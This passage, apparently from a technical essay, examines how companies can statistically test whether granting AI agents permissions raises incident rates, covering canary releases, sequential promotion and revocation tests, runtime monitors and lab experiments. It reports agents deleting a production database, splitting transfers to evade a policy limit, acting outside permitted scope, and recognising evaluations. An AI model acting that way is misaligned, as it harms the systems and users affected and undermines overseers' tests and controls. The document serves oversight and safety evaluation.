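If p is 1%, 138 clean runs halve the odds. If p is 0.001%, it takes about 139,000. Kaur then supposes that an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials. Even a perfect result then can't halve the odds if the incident rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. For an incident rate of one in a million, 100,000 clean runs would reduce the odds by only 5%.

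The boundary depends on the number of runs available, so a vendor with a million runs a day could detect rates well below one in 72,000. It also depends on the stakes. A company that considers a wrongly granted permission 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, needs the odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 9,200 clean runs for an incident rate of 0.1% and 92,000 for 0.01%.

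When incidents are very rare, a single incident is stronger evidence about the rate than a clean record, but in this comparison it only roughly doubles the odds that the rate is the higher of the two. The damage from one incident may justify withdrawing B, but the company has learned little about the rate.

Imperfect auditing raises the limit further. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of responses, whereas the ordinary zero-incident bound for a sample of that size is about 0.0004%.

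### Teams whose runs resemble each other

The formula treats runs as independent, but runs from the same team share code, habits and risks. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by a design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per team, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between teams. The same correction applies to repeated runs of one task, where *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses ρ to separate differences in task difficulty from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 prompts with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size.

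For rare incidents, ρ is usually much smaller, but a team may complete thousands of runs. Suppose the average rate is one in 1,000 and a team's true rate typically differs from that average by half of it. The variance between teams is then 0.0005², and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome at this rate is about 0.001, so ρ is about 0.00025.

The company has twelve teams, six in each arm, and each team completes 2,000 runs a month. After two months each arm has 24,000 runs, 4,000 per team. With m = 4,000 the design effect is 2, so each arm's runs are equivalent to only 12,000 independent ones, about half the number needed to detect a doubling. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because a team can never contribute more than 1/ρ, or 4,000, effective runs. After a year, each arm has 144,000 runs, equivalent to about 20,600 independent ones. With 24 teams instead of twelve, the company would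 have enough after two months.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by simulating software teams for 52 weeks as some of them adopted AI tools. Twelve teams were enough to detect the effect on how often they deployed software, but detecting a change of about four percentage points in the share of failed deployments took about 48 teams. Before-and-after studies of a single team can't detect an effect of that size.

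A switchback design avoids much of this problem if carryover is small, because a team's usual rate then affects both arms and largely cancels out.

### Models that change before the count is complete

Vendors may replace a model before a company has had the months that the table requires. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. That pace was unusual, but Fortune's *google shipped four gemini flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes an earlier series that averaged about one release a month. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon also replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app.

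If the experiment has to finish before the next model arrives, these are the lowest starting rates at which the company could detect a doubling:

| Assumed runs a day | Model lasts two weeks | Model lasts seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 210 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed model version, which a company can do for the length of the experiment if it is willing to forgo improvements. Otherwise it can upgrade both arms on the same day, compare the arms separately under each model, and combine the two estimates. The combined estimate is useful if B has a similar effect under both models.

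That assumption is usually plausible. Across the misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, the median change between neighbouring models was smaller than the median variation within a single model's deployment. But a few rates changed sharply. Extremist content, for example, rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If the effect of B changed that much with a new model, an average over both models would hide the change. Detecting it would usually take far more runs, because it is an interaction between B and the model.

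### Looking only for large effects

The cheapest way to shorten the experiment is to give up on detecting small increases:

| Increase in the rate with B | Runs per arm, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Expected incidents in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 78,500 | 196 |
| 2 times | 23,500 | About 70 |
| 3 times | 7,850 | 31 |
| 5 times | 2,940 | 18 |
| 10 times | 1,070 | 12 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough, because the normal approximation is unreliable when an arm is likely to have only a few incidents. At 5,000 runs a week, the company could detect a tripling of the incident rate in about three weeks but would need more than nine to detect a doubling.

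This is a reasonable choice if the company could accept any increase the experiment is likely to miss, which it should decide beforehand. An experiment designed to detect a tripling of the incident rate provides little reassurance that the rate hasn't doubled. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends setting the target at the smallest change that would alter the decision and reporting the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect.

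Because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power for safety studies. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this raises the number of runs needed to detect a doubling of the incident rate from 23.5/p to 39/p, an increase of 66%. If the company accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, it needs 25.7/p runs at the same power, 9% more than the standard design. I expect most companies would find that a good trade for a permission they can easily test again.

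*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends equivalence tests. The company would name the largest increase it could accept and keep B only if the confidence interval excluded anything larger. A result of "no significant difference" wouldn't be enough, because a very small experiment would almost always produce one.

### Near misses and severity scores

Counting more kinds of event also increases statistical power. If harmful attempts are 20 times as common as incidents, the company will collect 70 attempts in a twentieth of the time it would need to collect 70 incidents. Kaur notes that for ordinary test sets, a more sensitive scoring rule is the only way to move a type of harm across the boundary without running more trials.

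Near misses can mislead in an experiment on permissions, however, because a permission changes which attempts become near misses. Suppose the agent attempts 100 harmful connections in each arm. Without B, a developer refuses 90 and overlooks 10. With B, nobody reviews them and all 100 go through. Near misses fall from 90 to zero while incidents rise from 10 to 100. A company that counted only near misses would conclude that B had made the agent safer. Counting all attempts would suggest that B made no difference, since both arms have 100.

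The solution is to estimate two quantities and multiply them:

incident rate = rate of harmful attempts × share of attempts that succeed

The company can count harmful attempts in production, then carry them out on a disposable copy of its systems to estimate what share would succeed. For the result to substitute for a count of real incidents, graders have to recognise harmful attempts equally well in both arms, and the copy has to fail where the real systems would. The attempts also have to be of the same kind as the feared incident, because a hundred blocked connections to unfamiliar websites are little evidence of how likely an agent is to delete a database.

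Public records can't supply the missing share. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents in detail and found that the reports omitted both the number of earlier attempts to act outside the agent's permitted scope and the number that safeguards blocked. A company has to estimate the share from its own logs and tests.

Severity scores use information from every run, including those without an incident. Graders might score each run from 0 for harmless to 10 for irreversible damage. If B raised the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 1,570 runs per arm would detect it. But the average depends mostly on common, minor events. If B led to many more nearly harmless downloads, each scored 1, the average would rise without much added danger. A deletion scored 10 that happens once in 10,000 runs adds only 0.001 to the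 average. The average can stand in for the rate of serious incidents only if minor and serious events rise together, so the company should also report each severity level separately.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored each query by the estimated probability that it would produce a harmful response, so a query could score above zero even if its first response was harmless. They fitted a curve to the ten highest scores and extrapolated it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

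An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is far too coarse to detect a doubling, but a company can use it to anticipate a failure that its tests are too small to reveal. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. It also has to extrapolate correctly, and it underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases. A company could apply it to an agent by replaying risky moments many times, such as when a login fails.

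### Replaying the same tasks in both arms

If both arms receive identical tasks, differences in task difficulty should cancel out. Jarmak explains that the variance of the difference between arms falls by twice the covariance between their results. For binary outcomes such as "incident" or "no incident", the usual analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the arms' outcomes differ.

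Pairing works best when the same task tends to produce the same result, but agents are often inconsistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on coding tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, even at the setting that should make a model's output least random. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. Jarmak describes a comparison in which one task seemed to favour a configuration by 0.300 points, but the advantage disappeared after three runs of each configuration.

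For rare incidents, choosing the right tasks helps much more than pairing them. Suppose all the incidents come from 1% of tasks, in which the agent fails 10% of the time without B and 20% with it. The overall incident rates are then one and two in 1,000, and detecting the difference takes about 23,500 runs per arm. Pairing every task would reduce that number by only about 13%. If the company could identify the risky tasks and replay only those, it would need about 200 runs per arm.

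The company couldn't rely on hindsight alone to identify these tasks. Tasks that ended in an incident with B may have done so by chance, so the original runs can't count as results for the arm with B. The company should rerun each task in both arms from the same starting state. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses a similar method to find causes, rerunning harmful sessions with one element changed. It failed to reproduce 12 incidents, mostly because public reports left out what led to the harmful step. A company with full logs has a better chance of reproducing its own incidents.

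Replaying a task also requires a substitute for the systems the agent could damage. Williams and colleagues tested one on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the tools' responses using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to distinguish real from simulated endings. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

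Realistic conversations don't guarantee accurate rate predictions. In the researchers' separate forecasts for ChatGPT, the worst error was for the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

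An error of that size could easily hide a doubling. If it affected both arms equally, it would cancel out of the ratio between them. But an equal effect is hard to assume for B, because the agent with network access depends more on the simulated network than the agent without it. Replays are more convincing for A, where the company can run real commands in a sandbox.

### Pooling organisations

By pooling their data, ten companies with 200 runs a day each could detect a doubling of the incident rate in a tenth of the time one company would need. They would have to define incidents and record exposure the same way. They would also have to grant the same permission, since "network access" may mean 20 approved destinations at one company and the whole internet at another.

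Companies that combine their results should first compare arms within each company. Suppose B has no effect, but one company has 10 incidents per 10,000 runs and the other has 50. The first uses B in 10,000 of its 100,000 runs, and the second in 90,000 of its 100,000. Adding the data together gives 46 incidents per 10,000 runs with B and 14 without, so B seems to triple the rate. Comparing the arms within each company would show no difference.

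Public incident collections are even less suitable for this purpose, because the share of harmful cases in a registry such as Kumar and colleagues' depends on how the records were collected. A vendor is better placed because it can randomise a setting across many customers and apply one definition to all of them.

### Planted test cases

The company can also plant situations in which it expects incidents. For example, PocketOS lost its database after an agent ran into a credential mismatch. If such mismatches occur in 0.5% of real runs, and the agent causes an incident in 20% of planted mismatches, they should account for one incident in every 1,000 real runs. A few hundred planted cases can therefore provide information that would otherwise take tens of thousands of ordinary runs to collect.

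The estimate depends on knowing how often the situation occurs and on planting cases that resemble it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. One planted version of a credential mismatch is therefore a poor substitute for the variety developers encounter.

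Angell and colleagues also use a more formal method, importance sampling. They alter a model to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. A harmful response that is 100 times as likely in the altered model counts as a hundredth of a case. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor could use it more easily than most customers.

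The altered model must also fail in all the important ways the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely fails in one of these ways, a few samples can receive enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. Planted cases likewise miss any situation nobody thought to plant.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of the runs from every type of traditional test, compared with about 5% of real conversations. This makes a clean test result less convincing, though it doesn't prove that agents behave better in tests. Cases based on real tasks should be harder to recognise than invented ones.

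Repeated attempts by one tester are also easy to miscount as separate trials. Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 attacks, adapting each to the result of the last, has carried out one trial, not 100. A second trial requires the tester to start again independently. Kaur also recommends trying the procedure on a system known to have the fault. If the planted cases can't expose a known bad agent, their failure to expose a new agent is little evidence that it lacks the fault.

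### The objection that harm has to happen first

An experiment that counts real incidents can't detect an increase until some incidents have already harmed people or systems. If B doubles the incident rate, the company should expect about 24 more incidents under the standard design than it would have had without B. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma for new models, since testing them on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

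If the company would otherwise grant B to everyone, the experiment reduces harm. Over the same number of runs, a full grant would cause about 47 extra incidents instead of 24, and there would be no control arm to show that B caused them. But if the alternative is to keep asking for approval, the experiment causes avoidable harm.

The company can limit that harm by giving B to fewer runs. If only a tenth of runs have B, the expected number of extra incidents falls from 24 to 17, but the experiment takes about 3.5 times as long. Stopping early when the results are bad can reduce the harm further.

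Whether 17 extra incidents are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. The experiment may well be worth running if each is a broken test environment that a developer can restore in minutes. A company should not run it if each is a deleted customer database, and should rely instead on attempts, replays and planted cases in a sandbox.

For the rarest disasters, good results from those tests aren't enough. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Kaur argues that in such cases evaluators should require a different kind of evidence instead of larger test sets. For an agent with network access and credentials, that could be a verified sandbox, or proof that the credentials can only delete things the company can restore.

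## Canary releases and tests that can be checked at any time

With a fixed sample size, the company is supposed to analyse its results once, after the last run. But engineers who have just granted permission B will check the incident count every day, and if it climbs, they should withdraw B without waiting for the remaining runs. Software firms face the same problem whenever they release a new version of a program, and they usually handle it with a canary release, named after the canaries that warned coal miners of gas.

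### How a canary release works

A typical canary release has five steps:

1. Engineers choose the metrics they will watch, such as crashes or failed logins, and decide which results will stop the release.
2. They give the new version to a small, random share of users.
3. They keep a random control group on the old version over the same period.
4. A program compares the two groups as data arrive and restores the old version if a metric becomes clearly worse.
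5. If nothing goes wrong, the engineers widen the release, often in several stages.

Some firms already start new versions of agents on a small share of their traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting at 1–5% while engineers watch the error rate and how often the agent hands a conversation to a human. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends 5–10%.

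A new version of a permission is only a changed set of rules, so restoring the old one should be easy. AWS advises teams to keep a version history of an agent's tool permissions as well as its prompts. Teams should restore a configuration they have marked as known to be good, rather than simply the previous one, which may have been live for only an hour. The target is to finish within five minutes, and teams should rehearse the process every quarter.

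Many firms skip the control group. They release to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, and watch whether the metrics get worse than they were last week. This limits how many people a bad change can harm, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so a model update in the same week can distort the result. The developers who are still waiting for B can serve as the control group, provided the company chooses the first 5% at random. If it asks for volunteers, it will probably get its most enthusiastic developers, who may also give the agent the riskiest tasks.

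Both kinds of release differ from shadow mode, in which the agent only proposes actions:

| Method | Does the agent act on real systems? | What the company compares |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No | The agent's proposals with what developers did |
| Staged release without a control group | Yes, for a growing share of users | Results before and after the change |
| Canary release | Yes, for a small random share of users | Two random groups over the same period |

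GitHub uses these words differently. It calls its previews "staged" and uses "shadow evaluation" to mean making real changes to a disposable copy. It also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs later.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the false alarm rate to 5% only if the company runs it once. Each additional test raises the probability that a significant difference will appear by chance. If B has no effect and the company tests at ten evenly spaced points, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 100 tests, it is about 37%.

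In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed to be checked only once, in order to catch faults early. They simulated 100 experiments in which the two arms were identical and tested at the 5% significance level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the experiments. A sequential test, which allows repeated checks, raised none.

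The sequential test draws a band around the measured distribution in each arm, wide enough that, with high probability, the bands contain the true distributions throughout the experiment. If the bands separate at any point, the program raises an alarm. Comparing whole distributions also catches changes that affect only the worst cases and leave the average unchanged. Because a test of a harmless release could otherwise run forever, a second rule ends the test once engineers can be confident that any difference is smaller than a tolerance they chose beforehand.

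Netflix used the method on real releases of its viewing app. One release increased the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The test detected the problem after about 65 seconds, and the increase in the median delay was somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another release, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

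Data from before a sequential test can shorten it further. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) reports that adjusting for how each device had performed before its upgrade halved the average number of observations a Netflix test needed. A company could likewise adjust for each team's record before the grant. The gain would be small for incidents so rare that most teams have none on record.

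### Comparing incident counts when the rate keeps changing

The number of errors in a streaming app rises and falls with the number of people watching. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) avoids modeling these changes by considering only which arm each new event comes from. If the arms are the same size and the new version has no effect, the next error is equally likely to come from either arm, however many people are watching. This works as long as outside changes multiply the rates in both arms by the same factor. A streaming company using this method detected in less than a second a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

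Lindon and Malek also simulated repeated checks of event counts with no true difference and a 5% limit on false alarms. A standard test produced 654 false alarms in 10,000 simulations, more than the 500 the limit allows, while their test produced 37.

The company can use the same idea to test whether B doubles the incident rate. With equal arms, half of the incidents should come from the arm with B if B has no effect, and two thirds if B doubles the rate. The company starts a running ratio at 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 for each incident with B and by 2/3 for each incident without B. Each factor is the probability that an incident comes from that arm if B doubles the rate, divided by the same probability if B has no effect. When the ratio reaches 20, the company concludes that B raises the rate. If B has no effect, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the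 company checks it.

If B does double the rate, the ratio reaches 20 after about 55 incidents on average. A fixed one-sided test with 80% power needs about 56, so the company gains little when the effect is the size it planned for. It gains much more when B is worse than expected. If B multiplies the rate by ten, the company can stop after about 14 incidents. Lindon and Malek avoid committing to a single effect size by averaging the ratio over many possible ones.

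As in a fixed-size experiment, giving B to fewer runs limits the harm but delays detection. Suppose the company has 10,000 runs a day and an incident rate of one in 1,000 without B. If half of the runs got B, the company would detect a doubling of that rate in about four days, after B had caused about 18 extra incidents. If 5% got B, detection would take about 18 days, but B would cause about nine extra incidents.

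### A promotion test that allows daily checks

The company may also want to know whether the incident rate with B is acceptable in itself. Suppose it considers a rate of 1% unacceptable and hopes for 0.1%. This is a lenient limit, suitable only for incidents that a developer can fix in minutes. After each run, the company multiplies a running ratio by the probability of the result at the hoped-for rate, divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate:

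- clean run: 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.0091
- incident: 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

The ratio starts at 1, and the company grants the permission if it reaches 20.

The rule can be understood as a bet against the claim that the agent has an incident rate of 1% or more. The company starts with one dollar, gains about 0.9% of its money on each clean run and loses 90% on each incident. If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who makes fair bets and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. An agent with a 1% incident rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 and earning the permission, even if the company checks after every run for years. If the rate is above 1%, the bet loses money on average, so the limit still holds. Statisticians call a running total with this kind of guarantee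 an e-process.

| Incidents so far | Clean runs needed for promotion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 332 |
| 1 | 586 |
| 2 | 840 |
| 3 | 1,095 |

Each incident adds about 255 runs to the sequential test. A fixed test of the same 1% limit requires 299 clean runs, but it allows no incidents, and an agent with an incident rate of 0.1% would fail it about a quarter of the time. With the sequential test, that agent needs about 445 runs on average and will pass eventually. The sequential test also keeps past incidents in its calculation, whereas Taneja and Weber's rule resets the count after each rejection.

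The hoped-for rate affects only the speed of the test, so a poor guess can't make it unsafe. If the company hoped for a rate of zero, 299 clean runs would be enough, but a single incident would set the ratio to zero permanently. An agent whose rate is between the two chosen values may pass or fail. At 0.5%, it would eventually pass about half the time. A company unwilling to accept 0.5% should therefore set its unacceptable rate lower than 1%.

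### Revocation with less evidence

To decide when to withdraw a permission, the company can run the test in reverse. The ratio starts at 1 when the agent receives the permission, increases tenfold with each incident and falls by about 0.9% with each clean run. The company revokes the permission if the ratio reaches 20. Two incidents are enough if the second comes after no more than 177 clean runs. An agent with a 1% incident rate would lose the permission after an average of about 275 runs and two or three incidents. An agent with a 0.1% rate has at most a 5% chance of ever losing it.

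The company has no reason to use the same threshold for promotion and revocation, because a mistaken revocation only adds some approvals, while a mistaken promotion or a failure to revoke can cause incidents. It could therefore raise the promotion threshold to 100, which requires 509 clean runs, and lower the revocation threshold to 5. A single incident in the first 76 clean runs would then trigger revocation, but a good agent would have up to a 20% chance of losing the permission.

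Revoking autonomy should also require less authority than granting it. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), an agent can move to less autonomy without authorisation, and disagreement between the agent and a shadow check can trigger the move. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks and are subject to automatic "circuit breakers". If the failure rate for one category of problem passes a threshold, the agent loses autonomy for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to only giving advice.

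Some actions are so harmful that the company shouldn't wait for even one incident before stopping them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends immediately blocking any action that breaks a hard constraint, whatever the failure rate, and using rates to follow longer trends. It also warns against treating every action in a session as a separate trial. In an industrial trace, two of 25 recommendations were unsafe, which would put the true rate between about 2% and 25% if the recommendations were independent. Recommendations from the same session usually aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The company should therefore count runs with an incident, so that one misunderstanding that leads to three bad actions is counted only once.

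### Error across a series of grants

A 5% chance of wrongly promoting a bad agent may be acceptable for one permission, but companies rarely grant only one. If an agent is tested for five permissions at 5% each and should fail all five tests, the chance of at least one wrong promotion is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If it should fail only two, the chance is about 10%.

The simplest remedy is to set a total error budget and divide it among the grants. With a budget of 5% and five planned grants, each test gets 1%. If the company doesn't know how many grants it will eventually consider, it can give half of the budget to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The promotion threshold is one divided by the error allowed:

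| Grant | Clean runs with an equal split | Clean runs if each share is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 509 | 408 |
| 2 | 509 | 485 |
| 3 | 509 | 561 |
| 4 | 509 | 638 |
| 5 | 509 | 714 |
| Total | 2,545 | 2,806 |

Without a shared budget, the five tests would need 1,660 clean runs. Sharing the budget therefore requires about 50–70% more runs, which seems reasonable because the company would complete them anyway. The company could also divide the budget according to the harm each permission can do. If shell access (A) got 3% and credentials (C) got 0.5%, A would need 388 clean runs and C 586.

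A retry after a failed test must also count against the error budget. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, studies agents that propose changes to their own prompts, tools and workflows, and divides the permitted error across the series of proposals. Each proposed version must stay frozen while the operator tests it on new data. Results used to improve the agent no longer count as fresh evidence for the improved version. A company that fixes its agent after an incident and tries again for B is therefore starting another test.

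The method in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also shares one error budget across successive rounds of changes. It was tested on six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt. On average, the method needed only 19.4% of the test scores to decide whether to keep a new version, and it made no wrong decisions. Much of this reduction comes from using a fixed set of tasks and reusing earlier scores, so a company counting incidents in new, real work can't expect one as large.

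A company that grants hundreds of permissions might tolerate a few mistakes if they make up a small share of all grants. Statisticians call that expected share the false discovery rate, and Lindon and colleagues designed their method so that its results can be used in procedures that control this rate. Mistaken revocations accumulate too. Twelve teams with three permissions each need 36 revocation tests, and if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 84%. The company can accept that risk if restoring a permission takes minutes.

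### Recent methods for agents and audits

The tests above treat a whole run as one observation, but a sequential test can also monitor an agent within a run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores each of the agent's steps. It learns from past runs which sequences of scores are typical of success and which of failure. During a new run, it calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and stops the agent if this ratio gets too high.

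If the ratio were exact, they could use the same thresholds as in the promotion test. Because they have to estimate it, they set the threshold from the highest ratios reached in past successful runs. With their settings, an overall false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 116 such runs for this step.

E-valuator worked well on questions that require several searches. At a false-alarm limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. Even so, few companies would let a monitor stop 31% of successful runs. On mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the text the agent would otherwise have generated.

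A simpler method may do almost as well as E-valuator. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a single threshold, set using labelled examples. On mathematics problems, this monitor caught roughly as many wrong answers as one version of E-valuator. The other version caught more at strict settings, but with the weaker of two models it exceeded its false-alarm limit when that limit was set at 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues had seen similar violations when they used the theoretical threshold, and attributed them to errors in the estimated ratio.

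Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stopped failing runs earlier than a single calibrated threshold, whereas Schirmer and colleagues found that it raised alarms much later. Some of the difference may arise because Schirmer and colleagues measured the delay only for failures that the monitor caught. The two studies also used different verifiers. Verifier quality mattered a great deal in Schirmer and colleagues' tests, where the monitors caught almost all harmful outputs with a verifier trained for the task but less than 80% with a general-purpose one.

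Neither study measured agent incidents. To use E-valuator for incidents, a company would need examples of runs that led to incidents, and a company with a good agent has very few. It could create more by planting cases, but the monitor would then learn to recognise those cases and might miss others.

Sequential tests also suit audits in which the tester chooses each case after seeing the last result. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor concentrate on whichever type of case seems weakest. The statistical guarantee holds because the auditor places each bet before seeing the result. They tested a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to sample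 the weak categories and showed that some fell below the required 83%.

Such audits sometimes needed only about 20 observations, because the failures were common. Telling 58% accuracy from 83% takes about 20 cases on average, while telling an incident rate of 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 8,000 runs. Zhou and colleagues also prove that an auditor with a fixed number of cases in which to find a fault can't meaningfully clear the system before using all of them. A company can therefore stop a test early when it finds a problem, but it should decide beforehand how many cases it will check before concluding that there isn't one.

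### Where the software model breaks

Netflix could detect faults in seconds because its app produces a constant stream of events, and a video that fails to start does little lasting harm. Agents often produce no such stream, and their failures can do lasting harm. Jarmak concludes that when an action's severe failures are extremely rare, a deployment may never produce enough observations to assess them, and that even a clean record then can't by itself justify wider autonomy for that action.

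Fast rollback doesn't help much with irreversible harm. Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier configuration can't undo what the agent has already done to outside systems. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, while AWS allows five minutes to restore an old configuration. A canary release limits how many teams have a dangerous permission, but giving it to one team with production credentials may be enough to lose everything.

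Delayed harm can make a dangerous permission look safe. Suppose an agent exposes an access token in 1% of its runs and an attacker misuses the token two weeks later on average, with a constant daily chance of misuse. By the end of a one-week canary release, only about 21% of these incidents will have happened, so the measured incident rate will be about 0.2%. The company could wait before counting each run as clean, but it would have to wait six weeks to catch 95% of the incidents. Counting exposed tokens instead would be much faster.

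Sometimes the company can't separate the two groups. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives the example of a robot with a single actuator, which can't run the old and new versions at once. Engineers have to test the new version in a simulator alongside the robot. A production database shared by every team causes a similar problem, because damage by an agent in the canary group also affects the control group.

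The agent or its surroundings may also change during the test. In a promotion test, as in a fixed test, a model upgrade weakens the evidence from earlier clean runs. In a revocation test, a long clean record can hide a recent decline. After 1,000 clean runs, the revocation ratio is about 0.0001, so reaching 20 would take six incidents in quick succession instead of the two needed at the start.

Zhou and colleagues deal with this by dividing the bet among all the possible moments at which the failures might have begun. This keeps the limit on false alarms, but a change in behaviour takes longer to detect because each starting point gets only part of the stake. The company could instead reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Two incidents within 177 clean runs would then always trigger revocation, but the 5% limit would no longer hold over the life of the permission. An agent with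 a steady incident rate of 0.1% would lose the permission about once every 7,000 runs, or every ten days at 5,000 runs a week. Raising the threshold to 200 would make these mistaken revocations much rarer, but it would take at least three incidents to stop an agent that had become dangerous.

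## Laboratory experiments that switch agent permissions on and off

In a laboratory, researchers can grant a dangerous permission hundreds of times and count what the agent does with it, because the bank accounts and passwords are fake. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly by adding or removing tools and safeguards.

### The same requests with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open models requests to transfer money. A policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get around the limit. The researchers tested each request in three arms: a chatbot without tools, an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and an agent with software that blocked forbidden transfers. There were 50 requests of each of five types, for a total of 1,500 runs across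 the two models.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B: runs with a forbidden transfer | Mistral 7B: runs with a forbidden transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Urgent need | 12% | 18% |

These figures are for the agents with tools and include blocked attempts. A chatbot can't transfer money, so its rate of forbidden transfers is always zero. The useful comparison is with what the chatbot wrote. Llama never gave advice that broke the policy, so a company that tested it only in conversation would have had no warning. Mistral gave such advice in 18% of the arithmetic and urgent requests, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. For urgent requests, Mistral's rate was therefore the same with and without tools.

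The results on the arithmetic requests only weakly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that blocking hid nearly half of the agent's unsafe intentions. Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked them, but completed one in only 41% when the software allowed them. Blocking could not have lowered the 41%, because the software blocked nothing in those runs. Both arms used the same prompts and a setting meant to make the model's output repeatable, so the agent should have started the same way in each. In the printed example, however, it split the payment in one arm and tried to send the full amount in the other, so something else may have differed between the arms.

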